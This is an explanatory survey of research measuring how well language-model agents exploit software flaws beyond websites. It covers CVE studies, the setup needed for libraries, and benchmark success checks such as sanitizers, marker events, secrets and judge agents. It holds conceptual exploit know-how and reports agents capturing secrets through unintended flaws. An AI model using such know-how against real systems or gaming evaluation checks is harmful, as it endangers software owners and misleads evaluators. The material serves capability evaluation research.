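# How well language-model agents exploit software vulnerabilities beyond web applications

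## What is an exploit, and why were agents first tested on websites?

Software exploitation means using a defect in a program to make it do something its makers never meant to allow. People have long done this by hand, some to attack systems and others to find weak points before an attacker does. Researchers now also study how much of this work a language model can do without human guidance, and most of their early results came from tests on websites. Other kinds of software include code libraries shared between programs, the engines inside web browsers, and the kernels at the core of operating systems. Language models may be better or worse at exploiting these, and their performance is harder to measure there.

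A vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect that lets someone do something the software's makers did not intend to allow. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw to cause a security effect, such as running the attacker's code on the machine or reading a protected file. A flaw can exist for years without harming anyone, and a person who knows about it may still not know which input triggers it or what an attacker would gain. A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or short program that shows that someone can trigger the flaw, but it may fall well short of a full attack.

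People who find a flaw in widely used software normally tell its makers, who write a correction, or patch. The flaw then often gets a numbered entry, called a CVE, in a public catalogue named Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The entry describes the flaw briefly and often leaves out the steps for exploiting it. Many organisations install patches late, so a flaw can remain unpatched on their machines after it becomes public. Security researchers call this a one-day vulnerability. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the people running the software do not yet know about.

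Tests of AI systems simulate both situations. In the known-flaw (one-day) setting, the system reads a description of the flaw and has to work out the attack. In the unknown-flaw (zero-day) setting, it has to find the flaw first. Real zero-days are inherently hard to collect, so researchers often use publicly known flaws and withhold the descriptions.

The systems under test are agents, which are language models that act in a loop. The model picks an action, such as a terminal command, and the software around it (the scaffold) runs that action and returns the result. The model then reads the result and picks its next action.

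A library is code that other programs include, and it usually does nothing until they call it. A photo viewer, for example, usually relies on someone else's library to decode image files. A package is a library published through a registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). A website, by contrast, is a program that runs continuously at an address and answers requests from strangers.

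### Fifteen disclosed flaws

Early work on agents and hacking mostly used toy websites and capture-the-flag exercises, which are puzzles built for others to break. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, studied flaws in real software. They collected fourteen CVEs in open-source programs that they could reproduce, and added ACIDRain, an attack from an academic paper that exploits the timing of database operations in an online shop. Eight of the fifteen were rated high or critical in severity. Eleven became public after the training cutoff of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

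Their agent was only 91 lines of code and gave the model a web browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a way to run programs. The researchers rebuilt each flawed system in a sandbox, let each model try five times, and judged by hand whether an exploit had worked.

When given the CVE descriptions, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, or 87%. This is a "pass at 5" rate, meaning a flaw counts as exploited if at least one of five attempts succeeded; the rate for a single attempt was 40%. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none of the flaws. Two widely used security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, also scored zero, but the researchers could not run them on several of the flaws, including those in Python packages, so the 0% does not measure how well the tools work on those flaws.

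Without the description, GPT-4 exploited only one of the fifteen flaws (7%). Fang and colleagues conclude that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting one, but their results don't quite fit that conclusion. GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five cases, yet exploited only one of those five. If finding the flaw had been the whole difficulty, it should have exploited most of them, just as it exploited most flaws when it had the description. The description must have supplied more than the flaw's location.

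That something may be a search term. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) pointed out that the agent could search the web. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them a few lines long and each linked from the flaw's entry in the official database. In his view, GPT-4 was finding other people's exploits and fitting them together. He also gave GPT-4 a CVE description alone, and it failed because it lacked one detail, a particular file descriptor (a program's handle on an open file), which the public exploits include and the description does not.

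This is a serious objection, but Rohlf could not prove it. Fang and colleagues withheld their prompts at OpenAI's request and released no transcripts, so nobody outside the team can check whether the agent copied an exploit or worked one out. The 87% is best read as the rate at which GPT-4 could carry out an attack with internet access. That ability matters in practice, since real attackers have internet access too, but the figure is weak evidence that GPT-4 could devise an exploit by itself. Agents have since done so. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes two agents that built exploits for a flaw in QuickJS, a JavaScript engine, when no public exploit for it existed.

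### The flaws that were not in websites

Twelve of the fifteen flaws were in web applications, counting server software that people operate through a browser. The other three were in runc, Astropy and Symfony 1.

Runc is a command-line tool that starts containers, the sealed compartments in which many servers run their programs. According to *CVE-2024-21626*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, a leaked file descriptor in runc could let a process inside a container reach the host machine's file system. Astropy is a Python package for astronomers.

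In their introduction, Fang and colleagues give CVE-2024-28859 as their example of "vulnerable Python packages", but their own table lists it under Symfony 1, with a description that refers to PHP, a different programming language. NVD's *CVE-2024-28859 Detail* confirms that the software is a community-maintained version of symfony 1.4 and that the flaw works through the way PHP destroys objects in memory. The set's only Python package is Astropy (CVE-2023-41334). Symfony 1 is a framework for building websites, so it could also be classed as web software. Rohlf seems to class it that way, since he counts only one Python library and one command-line tool. The set therefore has two flaws outside the web, or three if Symfony 1 is included.

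GPT-4 exploited all three when it had the descriptions. Its only two failures were on web-based systems, Iris and Hertzbeat. The agent could not work Iris's menus, which depend on JavaScript. Hertzbeat's detailed description was in Chinese, which may have confused an agent with an English prompt. The three successful exploits also took fewer actions than average. The agent averaged 10.6 actions per run on runc, 11.8 on Symfony 1 and 20.6 on Astropy, compared with 24.3 across the whole set. Attacking a website can take many more steps. In one successful attack on a WordPress plugin, the agent spent 70 of its 100 steps finding its way around the site.

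So the first published result for agents outside the web was nominally a perfect score, but it is very weak evidence. It covered at most three flaws, and Fang and colleagues give no success rate per attempt for any of them. Rohlf's objection also applies fully here. The public exploit for runc is a simple command line, and he thought the write-up of the Astropy flaw was so detailed that he would have been surprised if GPT-4 had failed.

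### Teams of agents

All four researchers joined three others on the follow-up, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated in June 2024 and studied the unknown-flaw setting. It started from two weaknesses of the single agent. The agent seldom tried another kind of attack once it had settled on one, and long web pages filled up the limited amount of text the model could process at once.

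To solve this, the researchers divided the work among several agents. A planning agent explores the website and decides which pages to focus on. It passes instructions to a manager, which chooses among six specialists and can rerun one with better instructions if it fails. Four of the specialists each handle one type of web attack, for instance SQL injection, in which the attacker slips database commands into an input field, or cross-site scripting, in which the attacker plants a script that runs in another visitor's browser. The fifth operates the ZAP scanner, and the sixth is a general web hacker. The researchers gave the agents a few documents on their specialities and, where an attack needed one, a user account on the site.

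The test set contained 14 web flaws, all of medium severity or higher and disclosed after GPT-4's training data ended. Each had a public CVE, so none was a zero-day in the strict sense. The researchers checked by hand that the agents did not look the flaws up.

Using GPT-4, the team exploited 18% of the flaws in one attempt and 42% (six of the fourteen) in five. A single GPT-4 agent without descriptions of the flaws did roughly a quarter as well in one attempt and about half as well in five. A single agent with the descriptions did better than the team, by a factor of up to 1.8 over five attempts. The scanners again exploited none of the flaws.

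One of the four flaws that appear in both test sets illustrates the difference between the settings. The ticket-reservation system alf.io gave a secret key to anyone who requested a certain address. Fang and colleagues' single agent exploited this flaw when given the CVE description, and Rohlf remarks that the attack seems to consist of one web request. The team of agents, which had no description, never exploited it, because the address does not appear anywhere on the website.

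These results come from an old model, and web benchmarks such as CVE-Bench have since replaced them as a measure of current ability. Such scores depend on the scaffold as well as the model. When Zhu and colleagues put o3, a later OpenAI model, into the same scaffold, it did not improve the results, scoring 16% and 36%. In 30% of its attempts, o3 copied commands from the reference documents without adapting them to the site.

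### Why only websites?

Fang and colleagues had included a few flaws from non-web software. Zhu and colleagues left such flaws out because many need complex environments or have vague conditions for success, whereas web flaws offered "clear pass or fail measures". As an example, they cite the earlier tests on Python packages that let an attacker run code once a program includes them. To test such a flaw, somebody must first supply the program.

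Astropy shows why it is hard to test exploits against a library. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-41334 Detail*, one function in version 5.3.2 passed an argument to the operating system as a command without proper checks, so whoever chose the argument could run their own command. But an astronomer who uses Astropy on her own laptop can already run any command she likes. The flaw becomes dangerous when a downstream program, meaning one that depends on the library, passes an outsider's text to that function. A tester has to find or write such a program, and the choice largely determines the result. The exploit is almost trivial if the program passes the text on unchanged, and may be impossible if it filters the text strictly. The tester could also let the agent write the calling code itself, but success would then show that the flaw exists without showing whether an outsider could reach it. Fang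 and colleagues report that their agent wrote code that exploited Astropy, and they describe no program between the agent and the library.

The same goes for Symfony 1. According to the NVD entry, the flaw poses "no direct threat". It becomes a threat if a developer using the framework also makes the mistake of letting the program rebuild stored objects from data sent by an untrusted user. Testing the flaw therefore requires writing a program that deliberately includes this second flaw.

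Success can be fairly easy to judge outside the web too. A container escape, for example, succeeds if a process reaches the host's files, and Zhu and colleagues claim only that "many" flaws outside the web are hard to judge. Results on websites can also be ambiguous. In one run against a content-management system called flusity, an agent planted a working script through a flaw other than the one in the CVE, and people had to read the record of the run to tell the two apart. Websites are still easier to judge overall, and the difference was large enough to decide what went into the test.

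Zhu and colleagues also give a different kind of reason for interest in websites, which is that web flaws are often an attacker's first way in. This is a reason to test websites early, but it isn't evidence that other software is safer from agents. They excluded other software before running any agents, so no agent in their study tried to exploit a library flaw and failed. They acknowledge that a sample of web flaws in open-source software may be biased.

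The 42% also cannot serve as a high or low estimate for libraries. Zhu and colleagues built their system for the web, with a tool that drives a browser, a filter that strips irrelevant markup from pages, and agents that specialize in particular web attacks. When they replaced the specialists with one generic security agent, the success rate over five attempts fell by half. Most of these components would be useless against a library written in C, which has no pages to explore or forms to fill in.

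## What must an agent do to exploit a library instead of a website?

Before an agent can try an attack on a library, it has to install the library, work out which function contains the flaw and write a program that calls that function. A website already gives the agent an address to send requests to, pages that show what the site does, and a response to every request. The two jobs also take different skills. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, describes breaking into running systems as reconnaissance, choosing tools and interpreting output. Analysing a flaw in code may instead mean reading a repository, tracing data through it and running a proof of concept.

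A hypothetical npm package named pantry-notes keeps notes as text files in one folder. A program uses the package to open the folder, then calls the function readNote with a note's name to get its text. The function joins the name to the folder's path and reads whatever file is there. It never checks that the resulting path is still inside the folder, so an attacker can craft a name that makes it read a file elsewhere on the disk, a flaw known as path traversal. The function does stop if the folder has no index file, and it rejects any name that does not end in ".txt".

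If a website ran this code, an agent could open a note in its browser, change the note's name in the address, and read the response. An agent given only the package has much more to do.

### Getting the vulnerable version to run

The agent first needs a copy of the package from before the patch. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, built a team of agents that starts from a CVE entry, rebuilds the vulnerable software and then attacks it. The agents installed the vulnerable version of sqlparse, a Python library, with one package manager command. If the package manager fails, they build the software from its source code.

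Many cases are harder because CVE entries don't explain how to set up the software, and the projects' own instructions are often wrong or incomplete. Ullah and colleagues call setup the slowest and most complex part of the process. Of the models they tried for this step, o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, did best, setting up 32 of 60 projects. Some of the 60 were servers, so the figure doesn't measure how hard libraries are to set up. One common mistake, specific to packages, was installing the latest version, which no longer had the flaw. When setup failed, the models sometimes built a simplified imitation of the project, but a successful attack on an imitation doesn't show that the real project is exploitable.

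The vulnerable version of a library is sometimes no longer publicly available. *x.js* (Afonso, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1,738 security advisories for npm packages. For 37 of them, npm no longer offered the vulnerable version, and for another 5 that version no longer installed. The researchers now keep their own copies of every version their exploits need, along with the other packages each version depends on.

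C and C++ software usually has to be compiled with a suitable compiler and the right versions of other libraries. Ullah and colleagues cite an older study in which 43 people with security expertise spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, about ten hours per flaw.

When researchers test agents on websites, they set up the site before the agent starts, since a real attacker would find it running. With a library, they have to decide who does the setup. Ullah and colleagues leave it to the agents. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on C and C++ programs, a browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel, gives the agent the source code, the build scripts, the compiled program and a running target. A success rate that includes setup can't be compared directly with one that doesn't.

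### Working out the flaw and finding a way in

The agent next has to work out what is wrong with the code. The CVE entry for pantry-notes might say only that a crafted name lets attackers read arbitrary files. Real entries can be just as vague. *PoCGen* (Simsek, Eghbali and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of parse-uri, a package with a flaw that lets a crafted URL tie up the program. The package's CVE entry identifies neither the function at fault nor the kind of URL that triggers the flaw. Only 179 of the 560 flaws in the paper's main test set had a report that included a working exploit.

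A patch can supply the missing information, because the changed lines often show where the flaw was. Ullah and colleagues give their agents any patches they can find. Wang and colleagues withhold patches by default to make the task realistic, although someone attacking a known flaw in open-source software could often read the patch. The agent can also read the library's source code, whereas an outsider attacking a private website sees only its responses.

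Besides the flawed line, the agent needs to find an entry point, a function through which outside input can reach that line. Websites show many of their entry points as links and forms, but some are hidden, like the alf.io address in Zhu and colleagues' tests. For an npm package, the nearest equivalent to these links and forms is the list of functions it exports. Simsek and colleagues' system, PoCGen, combines a language model with conventional code-analysis tools. It loads the package, lists these functions and asks the model to rank them by how likely each is to be the vulnerable one. The analysis tools then look for a route from each candidate to a dangerous operation. In pantry-notes, the list might contain functions for opening the folder and for listing, saving and reading notes, and the model would rank readNote first because the CVE entry contains the word "read".

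To exploit a library, an agent must reach the flawed code through the library's public interface. Afonso and colleagues assume that an attacker can use only what a package exports, and they reject exploits that load its internal files directly. If pantry-notes had an internal helper that read any path it received, calling the helper directly wouldn't show that the package was exploitable, because programs never do that in normal use. According to *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026), a written description of a vulnerability leads the model to the vulnerable function but not to a feasible entry point or the conditions the input must meet on the way.

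### Writing the caller

A website already contains the code that passes a visitor's request to the flawed function, but for a library the agent has to write that code. For pantry-notes, the agent's program would create a folder with an index file, load the package, open the folder, call readNote with a crafted name and print the result. Only the crafted name comes from the attacker, and the rest of the program stands in for an application that somebody might have built on the package.

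To write this program, the agent has to know what kind of values the function expects and what must happen before the call. PoCGen collects examples of correct use from the package's tests and documentation. In Java, the program also has to compile. *PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) requires a single Java file that uses only Java's standard library, the target project and the libraries already available to that project. A model that uses any other library gets a compile error, even if its idea for the attack is good.

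C functions often take structures whose fields point to other pieces of memory, and the caller has to build these too. *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) describes a model that writes such callers for an analysis tool. The model looks up the types of the function's parameters and decides which fields must point to real memory. It leaves other values open so the tool can search for ones that trigger the flaw.

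An exploit's setup code can be longer than the attack itself. Afonso and colleagues store each exploit in separate parts, including the setup, the attack and a check on the result. For advisories published in 2026, the median attack took 7 lines and the median setup took 27. In 2021 and 2022, the medians were 3–4 lines for the attack and 7–8 for the setup. A few large packages with many advisories account for part of the rise, but the median setup is still 21 lines if each package counts once.

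The longer setups often involve starting a server or configuring a database, because advisories increasingly concern large applications and frameworks. Some npm packages are themselves web servers, so PoCGen has to determine early whether to attack by sending a request to a running server or by importing the package and calling a function.

### Getting the input past the checks

The attacker's value now has to get from the point where it enters, called the source, to the dangerous operation, called the sink. In pantry-notes, the source is the note's name and the sink is the instruction that reads the file. In the one step between them, the function joins the name to the folder's path.

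Real routes are often longer. In djv, a package for checking the structure of data, one function parses text into an object and passes part of that object to a second function, which turns it into code and runs it. Taint analysis can trace such a route by marking the input and everything the program computes from it. PoCGen's results improved greatly when it gave the model the traced route.

A traced route contains the lines that carry the input forward, but it can leave out the checks, or guards, that might stop that input. PoCGen therefore also shows the model the full text of the functions along the route. The agent can satisfy the first of the two guards in pantry-notes by creating an index file during setup. The second restricts an attacker to reading files whose names end in ".txt", which probably excludes most of the files worth stealing.

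Simsek and colleagues describe how PoCGen exploited n158, a small npm package. The vulnerable function takes two folder paths. It copies the first folder to the second path and then puts the second path, unchecked, into a system command. PoCGen's model correctly put the attack in the second path on its first attempt, but the first path led to a folder that did not exist. The copy failed, so the command never ran. The model then made up a different folder name and got the same error. It created the folder only after several more rounds, and the attack then worked.

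The n158 case also shows that this step can be easier with a library than with a website. A failed attack on a website may produce only a generic error page, but PoCGen could give the model the exact error, the lines that ran and the values of variables at each point. An agent attacking its own copy of a library can also retry as often as its budget allows without anyone noticing.

### Showing a security effect

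When an agent exploits a website, the stolen text appears in the response, but for a library such as pantry-notes, someone has to set up a test that shows whether the exploit worked. A tester could place a text file with random contents outside the notes folder, and the agent's program would print whatever readNote returned. If the random text appears, and the program did not get it another way, readNote must have read a file it should not have been able to reach.

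That condition matters because the agent wrote the program and could have read the file directly. Afonso and colleagues forbid this. Their setup may create the target file, but the attack may open it only through the package. Enforcing such rules is a large part of designing a success check. Gezgin and colleagues found that 116 of 338 runs on Java projects seemed to succeed, but only 65 of those reached the vulnerable code.

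The caller can also make the flaw irrelevant in a less obvious way. If the agent's program opened the root of the disk as its notes folder, every file would be inside that folder, and readNote could not reach a file outside it. Something like this seems to have happened in one of PoCGen's published successes, against tar-fs, a popular package for packing and unpacking archives. The path-traversal flaw in tar-fs should let an archive write files outside the folder chosen for it. The published program unpacks an archive into the root folder, and a file appears there. PoCGen's check passes if a file of that name is accessed in a folder above the current one, so the program passes even though the package appears to have put the file where the caller asked.

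### When a crash is only the start

Pantry-notes is typical of flaws in JavaScript, Python and Java packages, which usually misdirect a legitimate operation. A function that should read one file reads another, or a function that should run one command also runs the attacker's. The harm usually follows as soon as the attacker's value reaches that operation, so triggering the flaw is most of what an agent must do. One exception is the flaw in sqlparse, which makes the library fail on deeply nested text and gives the attacker nothing beyond that failure.

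In C and C++, programmers manage memory largely by hand, and a flaw usually lets an input corrupt that memory. Suppose pantry-notes were written in C and copied each note's name into a space that was too short. A long name would overwrite whatever came next in memory and probably crash the program, but the crash would not let the agent read any files. To get further, the agent would have to find out what lies next to that space and control what replaces it. It could then build primitives, which are partial abilities such as reading or writing memory at a chosen place. It would also have to deal with mitigations, the general defences that make this harder.

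In each task of Wang and colleagues' test, the agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and crashes the program. It must turn this input into an attack that runs code without permission, and prove it succeeded by retrieving a secret value it couldn't otherwise access. The attack depends on how memory is arranged while the program runs, which the agent can't learn from the source code alone.

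The way testers build a program affects what they can measure. A sanitizer, a build option that stops the program when it misuses memory, makes a memory flaw easy to detect but also ends the attack there. Wang and colleagues therefore rebuilt their ordinary C and C++ programs without sanitizers. A proof of concept for an npm package often demonstrates the harm itself, while one for a C library may demonstrate only a crash, so the success rate for producing them in one kind of software is a poor guide to the other.

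### What does "exploitable" mean for a library?

An agent can complete every step on pantry-notes without showing that an outsider could supply the crafted name. As with Astropy, that depends on the downstream program, even when the flawed function is the same. In a personal notebook program, only the owner types the names. A website that takes the name from a visitor's request would let strangers read text files on its server. If the website instead offered a numbered list and looked up the name itself, visitors would not control the name and the attack would fail.

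Checking whether a program calls a vulnerable function is not enough. *Triggering and Detecting Exploitable Library Vulnerability from the Client* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) points out that the input first has to survive the program's own parsing and validation. It adds that developers often put off updating a library because not every flaw in it is exploitable from their program. For an agent, judging whether a flaw is exploitable from a particular program is a separate skill from exploiting the library alone.

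Some flaws have no harmful effect inside the library. The npm package shell-quote turns a list of words into a command line, and a flawed version let an attacker slip an extra command into the result. Only the application that uses the package runs that command line. To demonstrate the harm, the agent would have to write a program that runs the command, but the ability to run commands is what an attacker is supposed to gain through the flaw. Afonso and colleagues left 74 advisories of this kind out of their test, so it omits some serious flaws, including the one in shell-quote, which they call critical.

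Tests also differ on which functions they assume an attacker can reach. PoCGen's program for n158 loads the vulnerable function from a file inside the package. Afonso and colleagues would accept this only if the package makes that file part of its public interface. Both groups let the attacker choose the values passed to the function. For n158, those values are the folders for setting up a new project, which a developer would normally choose. PoCGen's success confirms that the flaw is real, but it is weak evidence that an outsider could use it against anyone.

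## How does a test decide that an exploit worked?

A test of exploitation usually contains many tasks, each about one known flaw. A task has five parts. The first two are the target, which is the software with the flaw, and the build, which is how that software was compiled or installed, including which mitigations are on. The third is the information the agent gets about the flaw, and the fourth is its tools, such as a terminal and a debugger. The fifth is the success check, which researchers call an oracle. It is the rule or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded.

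Changing any of these parts can change the score. In one ExploitGym task, the input that Wang and colleagues supply crashes only a debug build of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The release build, which people normally use, reports an ordinary error. If the check looked for a crash in the debug build, an agent could pass by submitting the supplied input.

Wang's earlier test, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), measures a simpler ability, which is writing an input that triggers a given flaw. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures much the same thing using flaws from public CVE databases. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) records how far an agent gets towards full control of V8. PoCGen, the npm system built by Simsek and colleagues, has its own checks.

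| Test | Flaws | What the agent learns about the flaw | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoCGen, Simsek and colleagues | 560 in npm packages | The written report, without any exploit | A program that causes a set event through the package |
| SEC-bench, Lee and colleagues | 200 in C and C++ projects | A description with the sanitizer's error message | An input that reproduces the error |
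| CyberGym, Wang and colleagues | 1,507, mostly in C and C++ projects | A short description, in the main setting | An input that triggers the flaw |
| ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley | 41 in V8 | A short description and the patch | As many of 16 abilities as possible, up to running its own code |
| ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues | 898 in C and C++ programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | A description and an input that triggers the flaw | An attack that runs code without permission |

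The tests also differ in how much an agent learns from a failed attempt. In CyberGym, the agent can submit an input, read the program's output and try again. In ExploitBench, it can edit and rebuild its own copy of the engine and request a grade any number of times. The grader runs separate, unmodified copies of the engine and returns only a list of the abilities the agent has shown.

### How information changes what a test measures

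Wang and colleagues' CyberGym has four settings, which give the agent increasing amounts of information about each task. In the first, the agent gets only the source code and has to discover the flaw. The second adds a written description, so the agent has to find the code in question and construct an input that reaches it. The third adds a stack trace, the list of functions that were running when a known input crashed the program, which removes most of the search. The fourth adds the patch and the corrected source code, so it tests whether the agent can work back from the patch to an input. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of tasks with the code alone and about 9% with the description.

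Each task counts only one particular flaw, and an agent that triggers a different real one gets no credit, so the 3.5% is not the rate at which GPT-4.1 finds flaws. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) makes discovery part of the main task. It tests agents on finding a flaw, triggering it and writing a patch, with 920 flaws from 139 projects.

Benchmark designers also choose how to describe each vulnerability. For CyberGym, GPT-4.1 rewrote developers' patch notes and filtered out those with too little information about the flaw's location or cause. People checked 300 of the results and found the filter 96% precise. The median description is 24 words, but it is probably more useful than many CVE entries, such as the one for parse-uri.

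ExploitGym and ExploitBench both test full attacks, but ExploitGym gives the agent an input that triggers the flaw, while ExploitBench gives it the patch and leaves it to work out the trigger. An ExploitGym score is therefore little evidence of whether the agent could have found such an input itself. The difference between the benchmarks is smaller in practice, because developers often include a test in the patch that triggers the flaw, and Lee and Brumley left those tests in.

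Supplying a triggering input also affects which flaws enter the test. Some of ExploitGym's flaws came from sources such as code reviews and had no triggering input, so Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write the inputs and then checked them by hand. They left out flaws that the model could not trigger, which may have made this part of the test easier.

Agents may also be told what the check looks for. PoCGen's prompt names the event that the exploit must cause and includes exploits for three similar flaws. Unlike a person writing a report for a package's maintainers, the model therefore doesn't have to decide what harm would be convincing.

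### A crash or a sanitizer report

The simplest check is whether the program crashes. A sanitizer also catches memory errors that would otherwise leave the program running with wrong data. It prints the error's type and location.

A sanitizer report is good evidence that the input causes a memory error in that build, but it doesn't show that an attacker would gain anything. CyberGym's flaws produce 28 kinds of sanitizer crash, including null pointer errors, which often only stop the program.

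A check that looks only for a crash also accepts crashes caused by the wrong flaw. Large C programs contain many defects, and an agent trying to trigger one may hit another. In their CyberGym experiments, Wang and colleagues found 759 cases, across 60 projects, in which an agent's input crashed the program even after the patch. Most of these inputs had probably triggered some other flaw, and the crash alone could not have distinguished them from inputs that triggered the intended one.

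Lee and colleagues reduce this problem in SEC-bench by accepting an input only if the sanitizer reports the right type of error at the expected location. This excludes most unrelated crashes, but it can also exclude a correct answer. One flaw may cause bad memory accesses in several functions, and an agent may trigger a different access from the one in the original report.

Many serious flaws never produce a sanitizer report. For example, if pantry-notes reads a file outside its folder, it still uses memory correctly. V8 contains a compiler that turns JavaScript into machine code while a page runs, and a flaw in that compiler may make it produce the wrong machine code. According to Lee and Brumley, such flaws rarely cause a crash, and sanitizers miss them too.

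### Different behaviour on the vulnerable and the fixed build

CyberGym runs each input on two builds, one from just before the patch and one from just after it. To pass, the input must cause a sanitizer crash in the first build but not in the second. This result means that the crash depends on something the patch changed.

For this to work, the two builds should differ as little as possible. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs and retests them daily. For each flaw, Wang and colleagues searched the changes from the day it disappeared to find the one that removed it. They also dropped patches whose notes described more than one fix, because an agent could otherwise pass by triggering a different flaw. The check can still give a wrong result if a patch changes more than its notes mention.

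The test wrongly rejects some exploits, mostly because of the fixed build. If the patch was incomplete, an agent may trigger the right flaw but crash both builds, so the test rejects the exploit. Wang and colleagues found 18 such cases in 15 projects and replaced the fixed builds with later ones that no longer had the flaw. The test also rejects an input that gets past the repaired code and then triggers a second, unrepaired flaw.

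Lee and colleagues also compare the two builds, but they do so to confirm that a task works before including it, not to score agents' triggering inputs. When an agent has to write a patch, they check that the original triggering input no longer produces a sanitizer report.

Comparing builds may not be enough for more complicated targets. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), the successor to *SEC-bench*, contains 344 flaws in V8, SpiderMonkey (another browser's JavaScript engine) and the Linux kernel. It reports limitations in existing rule-based grading of triggering inputs and proposes using a language model as judge, but the agent still only has to trigger the flaw.

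### A marker event

A marker event is a harmless action that stands in for real damage. If an attacker could make a package run any command, the tester picks one harmless command and checks whether it ran. This suits npm packages, where the harm usually follows directly from the flaw. Simsek and colleagues use a different event for each of the five types of flaw that PoCGen covers:

- In path traversal, the program must access a file with a set name in a folder above the current one. An earlier set of checks counted only reading such a file, and Simsek and colleagues count other file operations too.
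- In command injection, the package must run a particular program, which leaves a file behind as evidence.
- In code injection, the attacker's text runs as JavaScript. It must call a particular built-in function with a set value.
- Prototype pollution is specific to JavaScript, where most objects inherit properties from one shared object. The exploit must add a property with a set name to that shared object.
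- In regular-expression denial of service, a crafted text makes a pattern search extremely slow. One text-processing operation must take more than 1.5 seconds.

These events are closer to an attacker's goals than a crash is. But the calling program could cause the event without the package, for instance by running its own slow pattern search. For code injection and prototype pollution, PoCGen therefore checks the exploit for lines that cause the event directly.

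For all five types, the test also checks whether the vulnerable function is on the call stack, the list of functions that have started but not yet finished, when the event happens. If it isn't, the exploit fails. A language model then judges whether the exploit triggers the reported flaw. In the main experiment, one of the researchers also inspected every generated exploit by hand.

The automatic checks can miss some wrongly accepted exploits. A search of the call stack wouldn't catch the tar-fs case, for example, because the package itself wrote the file. It could also miss a false success against any function that runs code passed to it as an argument, because the caller could put the marker event in that code and the vulnerable function would still be on the stack.

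Simsek and colleagues say that their checks have no false negatives by definition, because the prompt specifies which event the model must cause. Some real attacks still fail the checks, however. Suppose pantry-notes served only files ending in ".md". An attacker could still read other people's ".md" files, but no exploit could pass because PoCGen's marker file ends in ".txt". The search of the call stack may also reject working exploits, since JavaScript functions often schedule a slow operation and return before it happens.

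### A secret that only unauthorised code could read

ExploitGym checks whether the agent has retrieved the target's secret value. Each target's secret is newly generated, so the agent can't guess it or remember it from training. An agent that submits the right value must have got past the target's protections.

The arrangement varies with the software. An ordinary C or C++ program runs under an account with very few rights, next to a helper program that can read the secret. The agent has to take over the vulnerable program and make it start the helper. The V8 tasks work similarly, but Wang and colleagues first removed the engine's built-in functions for reading files and running commands. In the kernel tasks, the secret is on a disk that the agent's sandboxed process can't open. Gaining administrator rights inside the sandbox doesn't help, so the agent has to exploit the kernel itself.

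This check depends on a clear distinction between permitted and forbidden actions. Wang and colleagues excluded some scripting-language interpreters because their inputs are programs that can already run commands, so an agent could run code without exploiting anything. Astropy and similar libraries have the same problem, since whoever writes the calling program can usually read the secret directly.

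Capturing the secret is strong evidence of unauthorised code execution, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the check doesn't count partial progress, such as gaining the ability to read or write memory. An exploit that leaked a server's private keys could be very serious and still score nothing.

Failures are also hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every task and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. The highest possible score is unknown but probably below 898.

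### Why ExploitGym also uses a judge

Capturing the secret shows that an attack worked, but not which flaw made it work. Agents often found an easier way to reach the secret than the flaw in the task. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, captured 226 secrets, but only 157 of those attacks used the task's flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210, with 120 using the task's flaw. Across all seven models, about 36% of the captured secrets came from attacks that did not count.

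Wang and colleagues regard these attacks on other flaws as a sign of ability, but they don't count them as successes. Old software may contain flaws that are much easier to exploit than the intended one, and agents may already know about them. Attacks on other flaws also don't help a defender judge how dangerous the intended one is.

Wang and colleagues use a second agent to judge whether the attack used the intended flaw. The judge receives the task, the full record of the attempt and every file the attacking agent produced. It is also supposed to reject attacks that reproduce a known public exploit. The researchers chose an agent because the decision can require looking things up and reasoning over several steps.

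To validate the judges, the researchers sampled 59 attacks that had captured a secret. Two of them independently labelled whether each attack reached and triggered the intended flaw, then settled their disagreements. They dropped one attack that neither could classify. Of the remaining attacks, 30 used the intended flaw and 28 did not. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the human label in all 58 cases, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed in 56. In both of its errors, the Claude judge accepted an attack on an unrelated flaw.

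In the main experiments, both judges scored each attack, and people decided the cases where the judges disagreed. The judges agreed on 294 of 313 tasks, or 93.9%. Their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than the comparison with human labels, since two models can make the same mistake. One judge ran on GPT-5.5, which was also the model used in 210 of the 313 attacks.

The 313 tasks exclude the experiments that Anthropic ran, which covered Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. The Claude judge worked alone in those experiments, so the study's highest score depends on the judge that made both errors. The effect is probably small. The judge wrongly accepted 2 of 28 attacks on unrelated flaws (7%), and at that rate about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong. A sample of 28 can't rule out a rate of 20%, which would make about 17 of the successes wrong. Even then, Mythos Preview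 would still be ahead of GPT-5.5.

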